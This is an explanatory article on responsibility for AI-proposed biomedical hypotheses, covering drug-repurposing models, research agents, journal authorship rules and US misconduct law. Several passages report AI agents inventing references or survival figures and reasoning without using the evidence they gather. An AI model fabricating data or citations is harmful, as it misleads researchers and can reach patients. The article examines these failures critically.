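# Responsibility for AI-generated hypotheses in biomedical research

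## What an AI-generated hypothesis is and what it means to answer for it

Responsibility for AI-generated hypotheses in biomedical research is the question of who must be able to justify a medical or biological claim that an AI system proposed, and who answers for it if it is wrong. AI systems now suggest which protein a new drug should act on, which existing drug might treat a disease that has no treatment, and how a microbe spreads. People then publish those suggestions, license them, test them in patients and sometimes prescribe treatments based on them. Strictly, an AI-generated hypothesis is a testable biomedical claim whose content came first from an AI system, so a biologist's own idea does not count if a chatbot only tidied the wording.

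### A hypothetical case

Suppose a university laboratory asks an AI research agent (a system that carries out several research steps by itself, such as searching, proposing, analysing and writing) to find a treatment for a rare muscle-wasting disease. Two days later, the agent returns a ranked list of candidates. The top candidate is a diabetes tablet that has been on sale for twenty years, with a page of argument and forty references explaining why it should slow the disease.

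A researcher grows muscle cells from patients, adds the drug and finds that fewer cells die. This is validation, meaning an experiment that is independent of the AI system and could have shown the claim to be false. The laboratory can vouch only that the drug had this effect in these cells at these doses. It is not yet known whether a tablet can deliver that dose to living muscle.

The group writes a paper, and its authors vouch for the data and the reasoning. The journal asks a few outside reviewers to judge whether the conclusions follow from the reported results, but they almost never repeat an experiment. A company then becomes the sponsor, which means it runs the clinical trial and files for approval, and it vouches to the regulator for the trial data. The regulator judges that the benefits outweigh the risks for a stated use in a stated group of patients. Finally, the doctor vouches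 only that the drug is a sensible choice for one particular patient, who may have bad kidneys and four other prescriptions.

The sentence "the drug slows the disease" can pass through all of these hands in the same words while meaning something different each time. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) usefully frames this as a question of what claim a result licenses. If an AI-proposed drug works in laboratory cells, the licensed claim is that the system produced a candidate with support in vitro (outside a living body) while experts guided the work. A later reader may easily take that to mean "the drug works".

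The claim does not have to pass through every stage. The tablet is already on sale, so a doctor who reads the paper can prescribe it off-label (for a use the regulator has not approved) without waiting for a sponsor. Every Cure, an organisation that uses machine learning to match existing drugs to diseases, lists guidance for off-label prescribing among the intended uses of its rankings.

### How a system arrives at a hypothesis

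The older method is to train a prediction model on biological data. *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) describes one such model, called TxGNN. It is trained on a knowledge graph, a network whose points are drugs, diseases, genes and so on, and whose links are known relations between them. The graph covers 17,080 diseases, 92% of which have no approved drug, and 7,957 drugs that might have new uses. A graph neural network computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each point from the points around it. The researchers then tune the model on 9,388 known treatments and 30,675 known contraindications.

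For a disease with no drug there are no known treatments to learn from, so the model draws on similar diseases. Each disease gets a signature vector *p* built from its neighbours in the graph, and the similarity of diseases *a* and *b* is the normalised dot product:

sim(a, b) = (p_a · p_b) / (|p_a| |p_b|)

Most pairs of diseases score low, and a score above 0.2 suggests a shared mechanism. The model blends in the vectors of the most similar diseases, weighted by similarity, and scores every drug against the result. In the hypothetical case, the diabetes tablet might score highest because the wasting disease disturbs some of the same genes as a condition the tablet already treats.

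Researchers test such models by hiding known treatments and checking whether the model recovers them. When Huang and colleagues hid random drug-disease pairs, TxGNN scored 0.913 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the best competing method scored 0.873. When they hid every drug for a disease, TxGNN outperformed the next best method by 19%. The second test is fairer because in the first, a model that has seen an antidepressant treat depression can easily suggest it for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Both tests use only known treatments, so they don't show how often a new suggestion is right.

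When real treatments are rare, even a method that does far better than chance can produce mostly wrong hypotheses. Polanco and Newman (2025), in *Drug-disease networks and drug repurposing*, report methods with an average precision almost a thousand times better than chance. If only one drug-disease pair in ten thousand were a real treatment, a thousandfold improvement would give a list on which about nine in ten entries were wrong. Such a list would be excellent for choosing what to test in a laboratory, but a poor basis for prescribing.

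The newer method uses agents built on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's system. A scientist types in a research goal, with any constraints. One agent searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, another criticises them for correctness and novelty, and a third groups near-duplicates. A ranking agent then runs a tournament in which pairs of hypotheses meet in a simulated debate. The winner gains points on the Elo scale, which comes from chess, where beating a higher-rated player earns more points. A further agent rewrites the leading hypotheses by combining or simplifying them, another collects recurring criticisms and feeds them back to the rest, and the cycle repeats. People see the highest-ranked hypotheses at the end.

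Elo ratings rose steadily during the computation across 203 research goals, but the tournament's judge is a language model, and Gottweis and colleagues state that Elo is not based on independent ground truth. They also asked experts to rate the output on 11 problems the experts had set. Co-Scientist scored higher than the other AI models, with respectable averages of 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact, though the sample was very small.

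After Co-Scientist ranks its hypotheses, people still decide which ones to test. For drug repurposing, the researchers gave it 2,300 approved drugs and 34 cancer types, or 78,200 possible pairs. For one type of leukaemia, they showed the top 30 candidates to oncologists, who picked five to test in the laboratory. Three of the five slowed the growth of cancer cells.

The strict definition also works poorly when a person supplies the initial idea. Co-Scientist accepts a scientist's own idea as a starting point, and in one experiment it reworked experts' "best guess" answers until they rated higher than before. Under that definition, a reworked guess is not an AI-generated hypothesis, even if the system supplied the detail that later proves wrong. Working out afterwards who contributed what would require a provenance record, which is a stored trace of the data, prompts, outputs and human choices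 behind a claim.

Some recent systems automatically record where their hypotheses come from. In the drug-repurposing workflow of *BioMARS 2.0* (2026), the software takes candidate genes from the literature but keeps only those it can match to a node in a knowledge graph. Three trained copies of a graph network then score drugs against the corresponding proteins, and the software removes known links and caps the list of predictions at 50. When the graph yields candidates, the workflow skips free-form generation by the language model, so each candidate traces back to the graph. *El Agente Fármaco* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) describes a database that stores molecules and results together with how the system obtained them. A single request there can start calculations on a whole collection of molecules without the language model deciding on each one separately. Such a record is better than a chat log,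 but it may document thousands of candidates that no person or language model considered individually.

### How far the systems work alone

Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, sort research into four stages, using a scale that first appeared in Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald (2026), *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values*. Stage 0 is research without AI. At Stage 1, researchers use AI as a tool under their supervision and control. At Stage 2, the AI system works as an assistant with significant autonomy, but people still supervise and control it. At Stage 3, it does its own research without substantial human supervision. "Autonomous" here has the limited sense given in *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, an essay for the *Hastings Center Report*, where it means only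 that a machine can act without outside supervision, as a self-driving car does.

In October 2026 Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock placed current agents at Stage 2, but added that some could probably run at close to Stage 3, with significant limitations, if people let them. An agent's stage therefore depends as much on what people allow it to do as on what it can do. The agent in the hypothetical case is at Stage 2 because the laboratory set the goal, chose from the list and did the experiment. If someone connected the same software to a robotic laboratory and told it to carry on, it would move towards Stage 3 with no change in its abilities.

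Evidence on what the systems do in practice fits Stage 2. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems, most of them built for computing research, and classed nine as closing the loop, meaning that a result leads to a new attempt. In seven of the nine, the loop was a mechanical re-run. Only one, which predates language-model agents, had an outside check inside the loop that decided whether a result held. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) notes that laboratories have confirmed several biomedical findings from AI systems, but calls the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal".

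### Kinds of responsibility

"Who is responsible?" combines several questions. In a 2011 article in *Ethics*, the philosopher David Shoemaker distinguished three: whether an act expresses something about the person who did it (attributability), whether that person can be asked for their reasons (answerability), and whether others may hold them to account with blame or sanctions (accountability). Two further questions are whether the person caused the outcome and whether they are legally responsible for it.

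Resnik and colleagues give the example of a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child caused the breakage but is not morally responsible for it, because moral responsibility also requires being a moral agent who had a duty in the matter. The parent, who should have been watching, meets all the conditions. Resnik and colleagues argue that AI research agents, like the child, cause things but are not morally responsible for them. Some philosophers require less for moral agency.

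Suppose the cell result in the hypothetical case came from a faulty analysis, and the tablet turns out to speed up the disease.

| Kind of responsibility | Meaning | In the hypothetical case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Having helped to bring the outcome about | The agent has it, along with the researchers, the sponsor and the doctor |
| Attributability | The act expresses a person's own judgement | The idea was nobody's in the laboratory, but the lead researcher's choice to pursue it was her own |
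| Answerability | Being able to explain and defend the claim when asked for reasons | She can defend the design of the experiment, but cannot say why the agent ranked this drug first |
| Accountability | Having to correct the record, and facing possible blame or sanction | She must retract the paper, though a colleague did the faulty analysis |
| Liability | Legal responsibility for harm, which courts and statutes decide | A court might make the sponsor pay even though the error began in the university |

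All five apply after a failure, whereas epistemic responsibility applies earlier. It is the duty to have good reasons for a claim one puts forward and to check it as far as its consequences require. In *Epistemic responsibility*, Lloyd (2025) defines this duty practically and fairly narrowly, requiring a named person with published contact details to check every factual claim that came from an AI system. That would catch a false reference but not the faulty cell analysis. Mussgnug, Leonelli and Vallor (2026) argue in *Responsible AI for Research* that the duty is also hard to separate from ethics, because poor methods in science lead to harmful uses outside it. In biomedicine, a careless claim about a tablet can reach patients within weeks.

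The underlying worry is a responsibility gap, in which harm or error occurs and nobody can fairly be held responsible. Such a gap seems to arise when an AI agent makes the decisive mistake but cannot answer for it, and no human could reasonably have spotted it. Resnik and colleagues call that outcome morally indefensible and conclude that the humans who use the system must answer for the mistake. A critic could reply that wanting to avoid a gap does not make it fair to blame whoever was closest to the error.

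### Why AI strains the old arrangement

The old arrangement relied on people usually being able to say how they had reached the claims they put forward, and on ideas arriving slowly enough for someone to think about each one. Neither condition can be relied on now.

The pipeline in Every Cure's *Matrix Project* scores about 60 million drug-disease pairs, which a team of physicians then examines. At one minute a pair, one physician would need about 500 working years to review them all, so in practice people can look closely only at the top of the list. The ranking therefore determines which pairs nobody will ever consider, and a good drug ranked four millionth has no author to ask about it. Hypotheses have become easy to propose but not to check. Zitnik contrasts mathematics, where verifying a candidate solution can cost next to nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive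 and only partly informative.

More candidate hypotheses do not necessarily mean more variety. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports that 12 leading models from four providers converged on similar hypotheses in an experiment covering two areas of natural science. If that holds in medicine, a researcher who gets the same answer from three AI systems learns much less than one who gets it from three independent laboratories.

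Opacity takes two forms. A model's inner workings may be impossible to inspect because its output comes from billions of calculations, and, as Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald point out, the output itself may one day be beyond human understanding. Today's difficulty is mostly the inner workings. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran language-model agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific domains and classified the steps in their written reasoning. The agent gathered evidence but did not use it in 68% of the traces, and it revised a belief in response to contrary evidence in only 26%. Some of those runs still reached the right answer, so a correct result can hide a process that would give no one a good reason to believe it.

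The study is limited because it mainly covered chemistry, materials and electronic circuits, tested models from 2024 and 2025, and used one of the tested models to do the labelling. Newer models may do better, but the stronger models in the study retrieved more knowledge and executed procedures more accurately without a noticeably different pattern of reasoning.

TxGNN explains a prediction with a module that picks out the knowledge-graph links behind it, and Huang and colleagues checked that these links matter to the model. Keeping only the roughly 15% of links that the module marked as important lowered the model's score from 0.890 to 0.886, while keeping only the others lowered it to 0.628. A doctor can see which facts drove the ranking of the diabetes tablet, but only experiments can show whether the body works that way. Outsiders often have less information than this. Ding and colleagues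 found that 83% of their 24 systems came with public code, but only 38% with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

Human hunches are opaque too, and many good drugs began with an accident or a feeling that the discoverer could not have defended. But a scientist with a hunch normally had to build the case for it before anyone else would listen, and in doing so became able to answer for it. An AI system supplies the case along with the hunch, so a scientist can present both without having done that work.

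That is why fluent text is itself a problem. A tightly argued page with forty references used to be decent evidence that its writer had spent years in the field. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that a hypothesis "may be linguistically plausible but scientifically incoherent". Even a coherent hypothesis can mislead by omission. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers and has little access to negative results, so its case for a drug could leave out a failed trial that a specialist would remember. The lead researcher in the hypothetical laboratory, a muscle biologist reading a confidently worded argument about diabetes pharmacology, may not know what is missing.

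### Four positions

People hold roughly four views on who is responsible for an AI-generated hypothesis. Some think the humans who sign a paper answer for everything in it, whatever an AI system contributed. Others think each contributor answers only for the part they can understand, justify and defend, so responsibility for a large project is spread across the team. A third group thinks the AI system, or more often the company that built it, should share responsibility, because the people who use its output cannot see how it works. A fourth thinks the origin of a hypothesis hardly matters, because the reason to believe a claim is that it has survived tests, and the people to question are the ones who ran them.

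## The view that named human authors answer for everything

Biomedical journals already work on the view that the people who sign a paper answer for all of it. Many follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a small group of editors that publishes recommendations for medical journals in general. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four conditions for authorship, and an author has to meet all of them:

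1. Making a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data.
2. Drafting the paper, or criticising its intellectual content in detail.
3. Approving the version that the journal will publish.
4. Agreeing to be "accountable for all aspects of the work", which means making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

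The fourth condition makes every author accountable for the whole paper, but answerability for a particular experiment can stay with the person who ran it. In the hypothetical case, a statistician who signs the paper on the diabetes tablet promises to make sure that any question about the cell cultures is properly answered, not that she checked the cultures herself. ICMJE also expects her to know which co-author was responsible for which part and to have confidence in their work.

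ICMJE does not require any author to have had the idea. The agent proposed the diabetes tablet, but the researcher who grew the cells and counted the dead ones contributed data, which is enough to meet the first condition for authorship.

### Journal policies on AI

In January, ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations, along with a rule that all authors should be able to review the data behind a paper's results. The new section, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, holds humans "ultimately responsible for reviewing and ensuring the accuracy" of any content that AI helped to produce. *Use of AI by Authors* forbids authors to list a chatbot as an author because it "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". It also warns that hiding AI use "may be construed as misconduct in some circumstances". Authors should report AI used for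 data collection or analysis in the methods, and AI used for writing in the acknowledgements. ICMJE gives no example for an AI system that supplied the hypothesis, so authors must decide for themselves where to disclose what may be the system's most important contribution.

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, had taken the same position three years earlier. COPE (2023) holds authors fully responsible for their manuscript, "even those parts produced by an AI tool". Its reasons are partly legal. An AI tool is not a legal entity, so it cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement.

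COPE deliberately left a separate provision on AI out of its new Code of Conduct in 2026. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Guidance from COPE* (2026), COPE's executive officer, Natalie Ridgway, explained that the tools change so fast that specific references risked being out of date on publication. COPE expects journals to apply its general principles of transparency, integrity and accountability instead. Its guidance on retraction is more specific. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, COPE recommends retracting papers for undisclosed AI involvement or where there are "serious concerns about accountability for the research".

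Individual journals mostly take this view. Giusti, Filetti and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in oncology publishing*, examined the policies of 60 cancer journals in early 2025. A year later, Kelly, Neuner and Sabharwal (2026), in *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use*, examined 32 orthopaedic and general medical journals, 29 of which had a policy. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* and *Endorsement of artificial intelligence guidelines across leading endocrinology journals* cover two more specialties. Except in oncology, the table counts only journals that have some guidance on AI.

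| Field | Journals | Explicitly bar AI authors | Require disclosure of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncology | 60 | 58 | 58 |
| Orthopaedics and general medicine | 29 | 22 | 28 |
| Neurology | 97 | 97 | 96 |
| Endocrinology | 84 | 78 | 79 |

Journals state principles much more often than consequences. Only 21 of the 60 oncology journals say what will happen to an author who breaks the AI policy. Authors also disclose AI use far less often than detection studies suggest they use it. Kelly and colleagues call the ban on AI authors "largely symbolic", since an AI tool could not take final responsibility for a manuscript. They found less guidance on matters that could damage a paper's findings. Only 48% of the journals with a policy addressed references from AI, and 41% addressed data analysis.

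The policies also mostly concern writing. Giusti and colleagues found that oncology journals generally allow AI for language and formatting, and discourage or forbid its use for scientific reasoning and interpretation. Read literally, these policies would discourage or forbid AI-generated hypotheses, however well researchers had tested them.

Branas and Levine (2026), in *AI and authorship*, defend a stricter version of the view. They hold that human authors should be "solely accountable" for everything in a paper, and should also own the original research question and the final conclusions. They allow AI to help with hypotheses, and approve of a case in which AI models nominated a target for engineered immune cells to attack in tumours, and scientists then validated it in experiments. But they would not let a machine choose the initial question, because systems trained on past research would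 steer science back towards what is already known. In the hypothetical case, the laboratory asked for a treatment for one disease and the agent answered, which seems acceptable on their account. It would not be acceptable if the agent had also picked the disease. Cases in between are hard to judge, because a sufficiently original answer often changes the question.

### The argument from moral agency

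ICMJE and COPE state that AI cannot take responsibility, but they say little about why. Resnik and colleagues adopt the view that a moral agent makes judgements based on an understanding of its duty and acts because of those judgements. An AI system can behave in line with a moral principle without such understanding or judgement. They see too little evidence that current systems have the properties moral agency requires, including consciousness, self-awareness, a personal history and emotions such as guilt. They accept that this is controversial.

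The lack of moral agency first matters when a paper is ready to publish. Journals commonly require each author to consent to publication, and valid consent is an informed choice that reflects the person's own values. After publication, someone has to answer other scientists' questions, share data and code, correct or retract the paper if necessary, and respond to allegations of misconduct. An AI system might draft a good correction, and it can produce an explanation of what it did, but on this argument it cannot take responsibility for either, and sanctioning it makes no sense. Resnik and colleagues compare an AI agent to a car's fuel pump, which a mechanic repairs or replaces when it fails but does not blame.

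Resnik and colleagues conclude that the humans who use an agent have three duties. They must oversee it as they would a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher, expecting mistakes and giving critical feedback, because people are tempted to delegate more than they should. They must disclose exactly what the agent did, with its name, model, version and training data, in a prominent place in the paper. They must also account for the work after publication. Resnik and colleagues also suggest giving each agent a tracking identifier, like the serial number on an electron microscope, so that others can see whether papers that relied on it share a particular error.

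I think the case against listing an AI system as an author is fairly secure, even if the system had some moral agency. A university could not usefully bar it from funding, and the system's developer might replace it with a different version before anyone noticed the error. Resnik and colleagues themselves point out that it is unclear when an updated system is still the same system.

Even if an agent cannot answer for a false claim, it does not follow that its user must answer for everything it did. One could think that its maker, the university or nobody should answer instead. Resnik and colleagues support the claim about the user with the premises that a human operated the agent and that somebody must be accountable when research goes seriously wrong.

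### When the humans did too little to be authors

Resnik and colleagues begin their paper with an imagined scenario in the near future. A scientist assigns a project to a chief AI agent. Two weeks later, the agent has directed other agents and robots, hired a few people for jobs the robots cannot do, analysed the data and written a draft. The scientist reads and revises the draft, then approves it for submission.

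This scientist has reviewed and approved the paper and can promise to be accountable for it, as ICMJE requires, but has not contributed substantially to the design or the data. ICMJE states that general supervision of a research group is not enough by itself for authorship. The paper therefore has no eligible author. Critics have suggested that in such cases the agent should be the author and the paper should thank the human.

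Resnik and colleagues reply that people should be required to take part early and at the crucial decision points, so that they qualify as authors in the ordinary way. People who have not done so may be able to contribute afterwards, for example by auditing the analysis, proposing another interpretation of the data or repeating an experiment. Resnik and colleagues concede that this is less than ideal. They also argue that calling an uncredited AI tool a ghost author assumes the tool has an author's rights and duties, which is the point in dispute.

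This policy is reasonable for future projects but less helpful to an editor who has already received such a paper. The late remedy could easily become a formality, with a scientist spending an afternoon on an "audit" to be listed as an author. ICMJE's fourth condition doesn't prevent that, because a person can promise to be accountable for work they barely understand.

In biomedicine the problem is smaller than it first looks, for now, because a hypothesis about a drug normally needs a laboratory experiment, and whoever does the experiment contributes data. The problem is greatest for papers that rank existing drugs by computer without testing them in the laboratory, and it will spread if robots take over more of the laboratory work.

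### Other objections

Some critics, such as the philosopher Neil Levy, would drop responsibility from the conditions for authorship. Resnik and colleagues reply that someone has to be answerable when nobody can reproduce the data, an image looks fabricated, or a regulator has approved a product based on unreliable results. These cases are a good reason to want a responsible person attached to every paper, but a weaker reason to insist that this person be an author, since a journal could in principle name a guarantor separately.

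A second group of critics argues that rules about who wrote what are unenforceable because nobody can reliably tell AI text from human text. Defenders reply that ghostwriting was wrong even though editors could never reliably tell a clinical investigator's prose from a paid writer's.

Other objections appeal to the future, when AI systems may acquire moral agency or the law may grant them a status like that of a corporation. Resnik and colleagues answer the first possibility by noting that an eight-year-old will probably be an adult in ten years, but that this is no reason to let the child vote today. They answer the second by arguing that legal status would not settle an ethical question, and that even corporations, which have had legal rights in the United States for over 130 years, cannot be inventors under patent law. These replies work against proposals to make AI systems authors now,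 but Resnik and colleagues accept that the rule depends on what AI systems are like at the time.

### Recklessness in US misconduct rules

A journal can reject or retract a paper, but the authors' institution normally decides whether they are culpable. The US Department of Health and Human Services sets the misconduct rules for research funded by the Public Health Service, including the National Institutes of Health, in its *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024). All its requirements have applied since January 1, 2026.

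Misconduct here means fabrication (making up data or results), falsification (manipulating or omitting them so that the record is inaccurate) or plagiarism (using another person's ideas, results or words without credit). It does not include honest error. To make a finding, an institution must show that the person departed significantly from accepted practice in the field and acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. It must prove the allegation by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than not.

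Suppose the paper on the diabetes tablet contains survival figures that the agent invented. A researcher who told the agent to invent them acted intentionally, meaning with the aim of carrying out the act. One who noticed the invention and left it in acted knowingly, meaning with awareness of the act. Acting recklessly means showing "indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism". HHS had first proposed "without proper caution despite a known risk", as The National Law Review's *Research Misconduct* notes. The final wording seems harder to satisfy. A tired postdoctoral researcher who checks half the figures and misses the bad ones has arguably not shown proper caution, but is hardly indifferent. Hinckley Allen's *ORI Issues Final Revisions to 2005 PHS Research Misconduct Regulations*, a law firm's summary, links the final wording to a 2018 decision by an administrative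 law judge.

Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, argue that publishing unchecked AI output meets this definition. Generative AI is known to invent facts and references and to copy text, so anyone who uses it without checking for these faults is indifferent to a known risk, like a reckless driver. They apply the argument to nonexistent references, which they previously thought could not be misconduct. Their example is a review of a drug's side effects that reports that five of 100 articles mention a particular reaction, when AI invented all five. The references are the review's data, so the reviewer has fabricated data. An invented reference in the introduction of an ordinary paper would be poor scholarship but not misconduct, because the findings do not depend on it.

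By October 2026, no case had tested the argument against the user of an AI research agent. Resnik and colleagues wrote that month that such a charge would be unprecedented, and they asked for guidance on where negligent use becomes reckless. Findings that rest on recklessness alone are rare even without AI, and Resnik and Hosseini know of only a few.

The argument is convincing for someone who pastes in forty references without opening one. It becomes weaker as the tools improve, because people can more easily overlook a risk they rarely encounter without being indifferent to it. The misconduct rules can punish some of the worst failures of checking, but they don't cover most wrong hypotheses. If the laboratory's experiment was honest and the tablet later turns out to be useless, nobody has committed misconduct, however confidently the agent argued for it. Presenting the agent's idea as one's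 own might not be plagiarism either, because the definition requires that the idea be another person's, although ICMJE could still treat the failure to disclose it as misconduct.

### Blame without control

The most serious objection to this view is that it blames people for what they could not control. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that operators and manufacturers are normally held responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. But a machine that learns may act on rules that its manufacturer never wrote and its operator cannot predict. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

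In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for a system's failure tends to fall on human operators who only partly controlled it. She calls such an operator a moral crumple zone because they protect the technology and the organisations behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside during a crash. Her cases include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Accounts of both accidents concentrated on the operators' errors, although the automated systems had left them with a confusing picture of what was happening.

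The lead researcher in the hypothetical laboratory could end up in the same position. She did not choose the agent's training data, cannot see why it ranked the diabetes tablet first, and may not know that it left out a failed trial. If the paper is retracted, the notice will name her.

Resnik and colleagues partly accept this point. They acknowledge that universities do not usually hold a principal investigator fully responsible for a student's misdeeds. But a student, unlike an AI agent, can answer for those misdeeds.

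A better reply to the charge of unfairness is that the lead researcher did control the decision to delegate. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he is still to blame for the crash because he chose to drink and drive. Likewise, a researcher who cannot check an agent's work should not delegate it, or at least should not publish the result. Matthias dismissed this option as unrealistic, but it is much more realistic in a laboratory than for society as a whole. A researcher can wait a month and ask a pharmacologist, whereas the pilots of flight 447 had a few minutes to understand what was happening.

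The researcher cannot retrace the agent's reasoning, but she can still check its prediction by testing whether the drug keeps cells alive, and she can limit her claim to that result. If the rule barred researchers from using any prediction whose reasoning they could not retrace, it would rule out a lot of useful drug discovery.

The reply fails when a person did not choose to delegate, as when a junior researcher's supervisor has already built the agent into the laboratory's work, and when the user has no way to tell that a check is inadequate. A muscle biologist who reads forty real references on diabetes drugs, and finds that each supports the sentence it follows, may reasonably believe that she has done her job. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Scientific Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* reports a proposal for institutions to employ specialists in AI validation. That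 could help with both problems if the specialist has the authority to stop a paper, but otherwise it would only add another person to blame.

In these cases it seems wrong to blame the author, but it still seems right to expect her to correct the record. Journals already separate blame from correction. Under COPE's guidance, quoted in The Scholarly Kitchen, editors should retract an article they are confident is unreliable without waiting for an institution to decide who was at fault. Solari (2026) similarly argues in *Organizing ourselves for a conscious use of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Publications*, an editorial in a Peruvian medical journal, that authors can be wrong but may not disown what they published. The claim that named authors answer for everything is much easier to defend as a duty to explain and correct than as a rule about who deserves punishment.

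## The view that each contributor answers only for a part

Long before AI, many scientists could not explain every part of the papers they signed. The statistician on a cancer trial usually cannot judge the pathologist's slides, and the pathologist may not follow the statistics. Some philosophers conclude that each contributor should answer only for the part they can understand and defend. On this view, a paper with an AI-generated hypothesis needs at least one author who can defend the hypothesis, but not every author has to be able to.

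### Trusting work that one cannot check

The classic description of the problem is in Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), which discusses a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent some 50 person-years collecting the data, and one regional group then spent another 60 person-years analysing a third of it. Many of the authors would not have known how the team had arrived at a given number.

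Epistemic dependence means believing something because one has good reasons to think someone else has good reasons to believe it. Hardwig argues that such a belief can be rational even if the believer could never follow the evidence. Someone who refused to depend on others would have cruder and less reliable beliefs.

In research, these dependencies form chains. One scientist establishes a result, a colleague works out what follows from it, another combines that with a finding from elsewhere, and someone reports the conclusion without having seen most of the evidence. According to Hardwig, either people can know things "vicariously", without having the evidence themselves, or only the group knows the conclusion, and its members can say "we know" but not "I know".

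In either case, the chain has to end with people who have the evidence, and with an AI system it may not. When the agent in the hypothetical case cites a paper on how the diabetes tablet affects muscle, the lead researcher can follow the reference to the people who did the experiment. But when a model such as TxGNN ranks the tablet first, nobody at the end of the chain has evidence that it treats the wasting disease. The lead researcher has only a calculation and a record of how well the same method recovered treatments that doctors already knew. That record may be a good reason to test the tablet, but it is a reason to trust the method in general, not evidence about this tablet.

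In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig added that scientific knowledge depends partly on the character of scientists, because a colleague's word is good evidence only if the colleague is truthful, competent, conscientious and realistic about the limits of their competence.

### Research that nobody understands as a whole

The same problem exists in medicine. Kukla (2012), in *Author TBD*, argues that the decentralised, interdisciplinary research that medicine treats as its gold standard is "in an important sense unauthored". If so, ghostwriting by drug companies departs less from normal practice than it appears to, because the named authors of a large trial may be no better able to vouch for it than the ghostwriter was.

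Kukla and fellow philosophers Bryce Huebner and Eric Winsberg call such work radically collaborative research. Many specialists at many institutions contribute to it, and no one has a central view that brings their work together. Habgood-Coote's *What's the Point of Authors?* describes the case they contrast it with. Gaspard de Prony produced mathematical tables in France by employing political refugees and unemployed hairdressers, who only had to add and subtract. The three philosophers regard Prony as in effect the sole author, because he controlled the method and could defend or revise the results.

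Nobody in a multi-site drug trial is in Prony's position. Staff at each hospital make judgements, such as how sure to be before recording a headache as a side effect, and no one may know how every site made them.

A laboratory that uses an AI agent resembles Prony's office in that one person sets the task and the system carries out the steps. But Prony understood the mathematics better than his hairdressers did, while the lead researcher on the diabetes tablet is a muscle biologist who may not be able to judge what the agent produces about diabetes drugs.

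### Levy's three options

Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, challenges COPE's reason for excluding AI systems from authorship, which is that they cannot take responsibility for a paper. He takes responsibility here to mean answerability. He agrees that AI systems are not answerable for a paper, but argues that many human co-authors in radically collaborative research are not either. A data analyst may barely understand the hypothesis, and on a growing number of important papers even the lead author cannot answer for the whole. If authorship required answerability, many people whom journals list as authors would not qualify, so COPE needs either a different reason for excluding AI systems or a much shorter list of human authors.

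Levy considers a weaker reading of ICMJE's fourth condition, on which authors only have to make sure that somebody investigates any questions about the work. He thinks this requires too little, because a research coordinator who took no part in the research could do it. But ICMJE's conditions apply together, so a coordinator who contributed nothing to the design or data would fail the first one. Helgesson and Eriksson (2017), in *Responsibility for scientific misconduct in collaborative papers*, favour a weak reading in which co-authors must cooperate with investigators if someone questions the paper. If they are right, the fourth condition does not require the impossible.

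ICMJE's expectation that authors know who did what and trust their colleagues' work is harder to meet. *Allonymous science*, a study of nutrition research, calls it unrealistic for large multicentre projects, where the researchers may never have met.

Despite his title, Levy does not commit himself to dropping responsibility. He sets out three options:

- **Drop accountability.** Anyone who makes a substantial intellectual contribution is an author. Levy accepts that some AI systems might then already deserve authorship.
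- **Enforce accountability for the whole paper.** Only people who can vouch for all of it are authors. Other contributors receive a lesser status, which he calls "authorship-lite".
- **Require accountability locally.** An author must make a significant intellectual contribution and answer for that contribution alone.

If journals stopped requiring accountability, the author list would still give credit, but readers could no longer use it to find someone who can explain the work. If journals required every author to be accountable for the whole paper, many large trials would have no authors. Levy suggests that this might be acceptable, and that accountability might belong to the scientific community rather than to individuals.

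Bertolotti (2017), in *Science-Like Gossip, or Gossip-Like Science?*, gives a reason to be wary of that suggestion. Replying to the philosopher Søren Klausen, who holds that science can produce knowledge without accountability in the traditional form, Bertolotti grants the point but asks how one would then tell science from gossip. Gossip usually starts with somebody who saw something, but once it becomes "everybody knows that Joe is cheating on his wife", nobody in particular has to defend it. Similarly, a doctor who doubted a paper that belonged only to the scientific community would have nobody to write to.

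Levy says local accountability would change current authorship practice the least, since most people who now count as authors seem to meet it. AI systems would still not qualify as authors, because they cannot take responsibility even for their own contribution, so somebody else has to answer for it. In the paper on the diabetes tablet, one researcher answers for the cell cultures and the statistician answers for the analysis, but nobody yet answers for the choice of drug.

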